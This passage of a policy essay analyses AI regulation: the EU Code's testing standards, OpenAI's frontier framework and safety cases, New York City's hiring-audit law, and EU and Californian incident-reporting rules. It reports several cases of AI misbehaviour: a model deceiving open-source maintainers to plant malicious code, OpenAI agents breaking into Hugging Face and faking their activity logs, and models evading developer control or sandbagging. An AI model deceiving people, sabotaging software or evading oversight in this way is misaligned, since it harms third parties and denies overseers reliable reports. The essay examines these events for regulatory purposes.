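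Nearly all the numbers in the Code's testing requirements are about time. None specifies how many attempts a model gets or what score is too high. A regulator could use the Code to establish that a company tested three days late, but would need expert judgment to determine whether the testing itself was poor.

### "State of the art"

The Safety and Security chapter uses the term "state of the art" for both the Framework and the evaluations. METR (2025) quotes the definition as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A company that tests only as well as a typical careful competitor may therefore fall short.

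A major advantage of the phrase is that the standard it sets changes with testing practice. Suppose leading testers gave models ten attempts at each task in 2025 and a hundred in 2026. A company that still used ten would no longer comply, even though nobody had amended the Code. The Act's threshold for training compute is fixed, so it doesn't adjust in this way.

The disadvantage is that a company can't easily know what the forefront is. Developers have good reason to keep their best elicitation methods private, since these could also help people misuse a model. A small provider might run every published test and only later learn that its larger rivals did something better. The AI Office could help by publishing a dated list of techniques it considers the minimum and updating it twice a year. Companies would then have a specific rule for common techniques, and the general standard would still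 cover newer ones.

The Code limits how much effort testing requires. Under its recitals, a less advanced method is enough if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. For example, a model that fails basic chemistry questions after serious elicitation doesn't need a months-long laboratory trial. This rightly puts the burden on the company, which may use a simpler test only when the result is conclusive.

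Signatories also agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Lon Fuller argued for reading rules this way, and doubted that a ban on vehicles covered a truck displayed as a war memorial. A company that gave testers a broken copy of the model for 20 working days would meet the 20-day figure but clearly defeat its purpose.

### What signing does

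Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding. A provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it has met them. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and it promises them more predictability and less paperwork. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, however, so it doesn't give signatories immunity.

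In April 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories included Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Any change goes to the signatories for their consent, so a company could keep to the old text by not signing the new one.

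The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a decision on whether any company's testing was adequate. For now, the meaning of terms such as "adequate" and "similarly safe" depends on what companies write in their own Frameworks, what the AI Office accepts in private, and any shared interpretation that emerges from the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. The chairs who oversaw the drafting asked the Office to publish guidance continually as the technology developed. That guidance matters more than the biennial review because a frontier model can be released and replaced between two reviews.

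### How OpenAI turned the Code into procedure

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the Code and California's law. The document is a public summary of a fuller Framework, which the AI Office can read but outsiders cannot, so OpenAI may do things that the summary leaves out.

OpenAI's approach makes some of the Code's general terms more specific. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations with preset performance levels that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier. It then adds evidence from experts and decides by "holistic judgment". It documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. These steps are useful, especially the requirement to document those conditions.

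The public version of OpenAI's framework doesn't give the performance levels or a number for safety margins. OpenAI's example of a margin is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. It later did the same with Astra, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

Other parts of OpenAI's document are worded more weakly than the Code. The Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they have described and justified. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them, and that the trigger points "may include" an updated model or a suspected change in risk. It also "may" seek input from external experts, whereas the Code requires external evaluators unless an exception applies. The document doesn't estimate when OpenAI's models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. OpenAI may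 well do all of this and describe it properly to the regulator, but nobody could use the public text to hold the company to it.

The clearest gap in OpenAI's risk tiers is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of models to distort people's behaviour on a large scale, for example in election interference. It is one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, and the Code asks for measurable tiers for each. OpenAI sets three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it calls "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before it. That is plausible, because persuasive text does little harm until someone distributes it widely, but OpenAI could at least have proposed a provisional tier based on a persuasion experiment.

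The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the framework's upper two tiers for hacking repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies derive capability thresholds from the harm they want to prevent. Under that approach, a much lower limit on harm should normally produce lower capability thresholds. The same thresholds might suit both limits, but OpenAI doesn't explain why they would.

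Developers can also skip repeat testing for a model that stays in use. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception, which comes from the Code, avoids wasted work on a model about to be replaced. However, the older model may stay on sale for a year with an outdated report, and users may keep finding new ways to draw out its abilities.

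### Requiring an argument in place of a list

The Code requires its most rigorous testing before a model reaches the market, but a model can cause harm before then. For example, OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. Under the Code, the lighter evaluations during development could have led to a deeper assessment, but only if they had detected the danger.

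On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In a safety case, a company must explain why its test results, together with everything else it has done, justify concluding that the risk is acceptable, whereas a list of tests only requires the company to show that it ran them. A safety case can therefore fail because of a novel danger that no test on the list covers.

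*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, sets out what such a case should cover. The training team has to show how it finds and repairs training tasks that reward bad behaviour, and how it contains and monitors the model. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically. That is firmer than OpenAI's August rule, under which the company only "expects" staff to pause. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

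OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice in September and admitted that it could not yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release.

British nuclear regulators have used safety cases since 1965, and engineers have learned much about how they fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. It says most work on AI safety cases examines whether a finished model passes its tests. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing the chance of harm at every stage of development, and tests on the finished aircraft are only part of the evidence. A safety case for AI should likewise begin with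 early decisions, such as whether to train on texts about dangerous pathogens, and continue until the company retires the model.

They also found AI safety cases that cited evidence for a claim without explaining why the evidence supported it. For example, a developer might claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cite its failure at 40 practice break-ins. The claim doesn't follow unless the practice break-ins resemble what real attackers would try, the testers elicited the model's full ability, and the model was not underperforming on purpose. Writing out these assumptions lets a reviewer challenge each one.

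### When a good argument hides weak evidence

The usual objection to safety cases is that a skilled writer can make a poor one persuasive. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision someone has already made. Long cases are particularly hard to judge. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), but a reader who checks them one at a time may not object to any of them.

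Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, because a team that must prove a model safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes badly done safety cases, and that in a good one the company gathers evidence about risk throughout development and keeps a running log of hazards and what staff did about each. The team starts this record before it knows how the model will turn out, so the safety case can't be written as an afterthought.

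This is a good reply to the charge that safety cases replace evidence, but it only partly answers the worry about motive. The people who keep the log usually want the project to succeed, and if they record selectively, a three-year log may be even more convincing than a three-week one.

OpenAI's guidelines address motive more directly. According to Bu, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and independently estimate the risk in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders responsible for research, safety and science then review the case, and each can veto the run. Individual vetoes are a strong safeguard if the reviewers judge independently. If three independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5^3), while a majority will do so only half the time. But reviewers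 who read the same document, work for the same company and want to keep up with the same rivals are likely to miss the same flaws.

The dissent report resembles a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case, but Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but a dissent report seems well worth trying because it takes few resources and AI companies face more uncertainty than builders of military aircraft do.

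Safety cases also need some of the fixed requirements they are supposed to replace. Engineers in older industries can base their arguments on detailed standards, and Feakins and colleagues count the lack of such standards among the biggest obstacles in AI. Without them, each company decides for itself what a sufficient argument has to prove. The Code could set a minimum, such as external testing and 20 working days for evaluators, while leaving each company to argue that this is enough for its model.

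According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must submit a Model Report before release that covers their risk analysis, safeguards and external evaluations. OpenAI's guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and require that auditors have enough access to verify it. If a signatory also attached the dissent report to its Model Report, the AI Office would see the best case against release, written by someone who knows the model, instead of having to infer the objections from the company's own account.

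## New York City's required audit of hiring software

Under the EU Code, companies have to argue that their testing was good enough. New York City's test for hiring software is more exact because an auditor divides one percentage by another, and anyone with the same data can check the result. The law's weak point is its scope. It applies only when an employer relies heavily on the software, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether they do.

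The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has completed a "bias audit" of it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary online. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

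### When software "substantially assists" a decision

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. That phrase could cover almost anything a recruiter looks at, so the department defined it in its rules. An employer's use of a tool counts if the employer does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
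- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The table applies this test to four invented employers, none of which lets the software overrule anyone.

| Weight of software score | Weight of interview | Weight of work sample | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| 34% | 33% | 33% | Yes |
| 33% | 34% | 33% | No |
| 45% | 50% | 5% | No |

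The law doesn't cover a score worth 45% of the decision, even though it covers one worth 34%. Most people would say that a score worth 45% "substantially assists" a decision, so the department made the term exact partly by narrowing its meaning. It said it had changed an earlier draft of the definition "to ensure greater focus", after comments from employers, software vendors and advocacy groups.

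The test also works only if someone knows the weights. A recruiter who reads a CV with a software score beside it doesn't assign percentages to either. The rules give a cutoff ("more than any other criterion") but no way to measure whether an employer exceeds it. An inspector could start with the employer's records. If recruiters advance 95% of the candidates the software recommends and 5% of the rest, the score may well be deciding the outcome, even if the company's written procedure gives it less weight. This wouldn't be proof, because recruiters and software might agree when both judge candidates well.

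Having a person make the final choice doesn't by itself exempt an employer from the audit. In the department's own example, an employer needs an audit for a tool that only screens CVs at the start. But the rules cover only techniques in which a computer helps to choose the inputs or their importance, so they exclude a hand-written rule that rejects anyone with a gap in employment, even if it rejects mothers at a much higher rate than fathers. They also define a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific job, which leaves out people whom software passed over when it searched online profiles for potential recruits.

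As a result, two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the same tool could assess an applicant at two employers, with an audit protecting the applicant at only one, depending on how each employer describes its internal process.

### The impact ratio

Once the law applies, the auditor has a clear job. For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, meaning the share of applicants who advance, and then the impact ratio:

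impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 60 of 200 applicants in one group advance and 40 of 200 in another. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean both groups advanced at the same rate.

Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader categories. In an example in the city's rules, women have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. That figure is based on only 17 applicants, of whom seven advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

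Because small groups produce unstable numbers, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. The rule is statistically sound, but Wright and colleagues found that auditors had used it to omit a fifth of the impact ratios in published audits, mostly those for indigenous groups. Auditors could often avoid these omissions by combining several years of data.

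When a tool scores applicants but doesn't select them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers, however, interview half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of 100 apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The employer interviews the top 20, of whom 16 come from one group and four from the other. The official impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for interviews is 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25.

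Pooling can also hide a gap. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. This invented example shows the arithmetic.

| Job | Group A advancing | Group B advancing | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
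| Sales | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

The rules don't require separate ratios for each job. They also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from many of a vendor's customers, provided the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. An employer with a bad ratio could therefore publish a good one based mostly on other companies' data.

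The rules also leave auditors to decide how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An audit may exclude certain historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the summary discloses this. So although the formula is exact, its inputs depend on several choices.

### No pass mark

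The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.10, once the audit is public. According to city guidance quoted by Wright and colleagues, the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit. New York specifies what to measure and how, but leaves out two of the seven parts of an operational definition, the cutoff and the consequence.

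US employment practice does have a cutoff, the federal four-fifths guideline. Under it, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process may have a "disparate impact", meaning it puts a group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. In the earlier example, the ratio would have reached 0.8 if 48 people from the second group had advanced instead of 40. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the tool measures something the job requires, and an employer with a higher ratio can still be sued. The guideline works as an escalation threshold because investigators and lawyers use it to decide where to look harder.

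New York adopted the federal formula but not the federal threshold of 0.8. This omission is defensible because the threshold is arbitrary, and with small groups chance alone can push a fair tool below it. The council could also hope that publicity would make a threshold unnecessary, as applicants avoided employers with bad ratios and employers avoided vendors with bad tools.

That hope depends on people finding the audits and being able to use them. An applicant who finds a ratio of 0.75 still can't tell whether human recruiters would do better, because nobody has to audit recruiters. The applicant may also have no way to avoid the software. Local Law 144 requires employers to explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but it doesn't require them to offer one.

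Publishing a bad ratio is also risky for the employer, since a federal investigator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence. The federal risk may be shrinking. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact protections. Burrows, who formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, regards traditional civil rights law as one of the few tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. If federal enforcement weakens, the city law will also weaken, because it relies on others to act on the published ratios.

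### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues organised 155 students to look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

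They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14, or about 5%, had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Still, 5% is surprisingly low, given that surveys suggest AI hiring tools are widespread.

It would be natural to conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law, but the researchers were careful not to. They coined the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders find no evidence of compliance and can't tell whether there has been a breach, because they don't know whether the law applies. An audit could be missing for any of these reasons:

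| Why no audit turned up | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but has decided not to post it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
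| It posted the audit somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

A missing notice proves even less, because employers may send notices by post or email.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. There is reason to doubt that the tools were as fair as this suggests. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), in which auditors said in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to post it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas but took it down before the students began.

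An employer can save money by withholding a bad audit, because the fines for a violation that lasts all year total at most 365 × $1,500 = $547,500, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. This incentive is strongest for the employers with the worst results.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found more audits. They collected every public one they knew of as of early November 2024, for a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They didn't use the same sample of employers, so their count doesn't show how much the 5% rate had changed.

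### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department received very few real complaints. It might not have received many more even if every call had gone through, because a rejected applicant can't easily tell that software was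 involved, let alone how much weight it had.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department had largely ignored its own investigation procedures and the city's technical experts.

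In its reply, the department said that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The explanation about resources is fair, but the lack of evidence is a weak argument, because an agency that waits for complaints and doesn't receive them won't find much evidence either way.

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to fix complaint handling, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

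A new mayor took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) listed AI-driven discrimination among the department's interests. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department still has to divide its attention between hiring software, personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

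The New York City Council also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees in Local Law 25 of 2026, which reuses the 2021 law's definition of a hiring tool. If those conducting the study also adopt the department's three-part test, they will leave out the tools that employers have exempted.

### A narrow definition or weak enforcement?

Audits may be scarce because the definition lets most employers exempt themselves, or because employers that know the law covers them ignore it, since nobody checks.

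The best evidence for the first explanation comes from the employers. Of the 26 that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool. The timing also supports this explanation a little, because the students searched before employers could have learned how lax enforcement would be. But the researchers had sent 387 survey emails, and a company knowingly breaking the law had little reason to answer.

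The withheld audits are the best evidence for the second explanation. A company that pays for an audit and then withholds the result has a tool that falls under the law's definition, but has decided that the risk of a fine is smaller than the risk of publicity. The interviews don't show how common this is.

The Comptroller's figures are strong evidence of weak enforcement, but they don't explain why other employers posted no audit. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the 17 potential violations show only that the department missed faults in audits it could see.

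The definition probably accounts for more of the gap, although the evidence is thin and the two causes reinforce each other. An employer can safely interpret "more than any other criterion" in its own favor when nobody will challenge it. The department can't easily challenge that interpretation because it would need to see how recruiters use the scores.

Random inspections would distinguish between the explanations much better. The department could pick 100 employers at random from those that have posted no audit, find out what software each one uses, and compare the employer's stated weights with its hiring records. Suppose 60 of them use scoring software. If 50 of the 60 fall outside the three-part test, the definition is the main problem, and more inspectors won't produce many more audits. If 50 fall inside it, the wording is adequate and the city needs to enforce the law. Vendors' customer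 lists would help by showing which employers have a tool, even if the employers don't admit it.

The department's new resources also allow a natural experiment. If it enforces the same definition more strictly and the number of audits rises sharply, weak enforcement was a large part of the reason there were so few. If the number hardly changes, either most employers were outside the law all along or they responded by cutting the software's weight from 34% to 33%. The department would need to record the weights before and after to tell which.

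Wright and colleagues propose changing the definition now to cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also propose putting all audits in one public repository. The broader definition would end most self-exemption, but it would require audits of tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. It would also remove a useful incentive, because employers can currently avoid an audit by relying less on software. One employer in the survey had stopped using these tools for New York jobs.

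A smaller change would keep that incentive. The city could require any employer that uses scoring software without an audit to file a one-page statement that names the tool, says how much weight its scores carry and explains why the law doesn't apply. Until the employer filed the statement, the tool would count as covered. Employers could still exempt themselves, but only in writing, which would give inspectors a specific claim to check.

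## Which AI incidents must be reported: EU and California rules

EU and Californian law require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities. The developer is usually the first to judge whether an event must be reported, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the audit law covers their software.

### The two definitions

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

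- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious harm to the environment or to property
- "serious and irreversible disruption" to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights".

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, lists four kinds:

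- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

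A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

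*Article 73* of the EU AI Act covers reporting for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. General-purpose models with systemic risk have separate reporting duties, and the Code of Practice supplies their deadlines.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | The model's developer |
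| To whom | The market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 15 days, under the Code | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or for breaches that harm people's collective interests in several EU countries | Under the Code, 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, to a suitable authority such as the police |

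Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of these systems may therefore not have to report incidents until then. The reporting duty for models with systemic risk already applies, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

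The next table applies both definitions to invented cases in which both laws cover the AI involved and no model deceives its developer.

| Case | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot's mistake leads to one patient's death | Yes | No |
| A model evades its developer's control and causes one person minor cuts | Probably not | Yes |
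| A model evades its developer's control and does $900 million of damage, hurting nobody | Yes | No |
| Thieves copy a model's weights but haven't used them yet | Not under the Act's definition, though the Code's five-day deadline covers weight theft | No |

California's definition is sometimes broader than the EU's, because any bodily injury makes an incident reportable if the developer has lost control of a model. But its main numerical thresholds are so high that the news would cover most incidents that meet them anyway.

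The 24-hour rule has an odd gap because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, and loss of control becomes one only when it injures or kills someone. If a model escaped its developer's control and was about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the law, read literally, wouldn't require a report until a patient was hurt, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

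SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It does not require the same for the definition of "critical safety incident", which most needs regular review.

### How serious is "serious"?

The EU definition depends heavily on the word "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers of high-risk systems should interpret it. The Act required guidance by August 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft does not cover general-purpose models, but the same definition applies to them, so the draft is still the best indication of what the definition means.

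Some of the draft's tests are easy to apply. Harm to health can be serious if it puts someone in hospital or impairs a body function, even temporarily. An AI system counts as causing harm if the harm would not have happened without it, including when a doctor relies on the system's wrong reading of a scan.

The test for property damage is less successful because it can exclude large losses and include trivial ones. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Damage of €4 million that stops production at a €100 million factory therefore falls below the limit, while €10 of damage that ruins a €100 kettle exceeds it. The draft also lists wider factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, which a sensible official would use to correct both results.

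For infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible, for example because physical equipment has to be rebuilt or essential records are lost for good. A three-day regional blackout might therefore not qualify if the power came back and nobody was hurt. Under the draft, a provider that can't tell after two days whether the disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway.

In the fundamental-rights category, the Commission wants reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale", such as hiring software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The draft doesn't specify how many people must be affected to count as "a large scale", or how big a gap between groups amounts to exclusion. With a figure like the American four-fifths guideline, a provider would at least know when to investigate further.

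### A test that went wrong without causing harm

In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models it tested internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking, but had not told them to deceive anyone. It ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs.

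This was probably not a serious incident under the AI Act. Nobody died or fell ill, no infrastructure failed, and the attack did no serious damage to property or the environment. Deceiving the maintainers arguably breached a duty that protects their rights, but one project is far from the "large scale" in the Commission's draft. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, which makes the answer a little less certain. But the attack failed, and the Code calls for data on near misses only in a report about a separate, serious incident.

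The incident more clearly falls outside California's definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires deception "against the frontier developer", but the model deceived outsiders rather than its developer, Anthropic, during a test that AISI, a government body, was running. It is less clear whether the incident meets that category's other conditions, since AISI designed the test to measure hacking, and an AI system that deceives strangers to plant malicious code might well indicate greater catastrophic risk. But a developer has to report an event only if it meets every condition, so Anthropic would not have to report this one.

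AISI disclosed the incident anyway. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others who were affected. A private company that found the same behaviour in its own tests might not have disclosed it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and even that did not clearly trigger a duty to report. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026).

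Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a more tentative conclusion in July. They also ruled out the three categories that require harm, then examined each condition of the deception category. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI, though public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation was arguably not designed to elicit this behaviour. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the incident caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

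*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (KQED, 2026) reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, a broader reading of the evaluation exception than Arnold and Llerena's. The statute supports their narrower reading, because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

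Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation published in late August found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like deceiving the developer, but it came to light after the official had told lawmakers that the incident did not meet the reporting conditions. As Arnold and Llerena point out, nobody can tell whether an event meets these conditions without the kind of information a report is supposed to provide.

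One proposed solution is to require reports of events that are likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, whether or not anyone has been hurt. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same problem as California's law because they define a critical safety incident in the same way.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for the design faults that cause such gaps. They first wrote their own framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through its eight criteria in order.

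| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as many do for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did it involve AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or loss of developer control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together? |
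| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to coordinate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? |

Meeting the third criterion leads directly to escalation, even without confirmed harm. So does severe harm that spreads across borders. A near miss, or a less severe incident that matters to other countries, leads to an "alert", meaning that governments should share information or offer help. The framework discards all other cases.

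Gomez and colleagues then applied the framework to ten incidents. Five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severe when judged as a pattern |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when judged as a pattern |
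| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A network of websites fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
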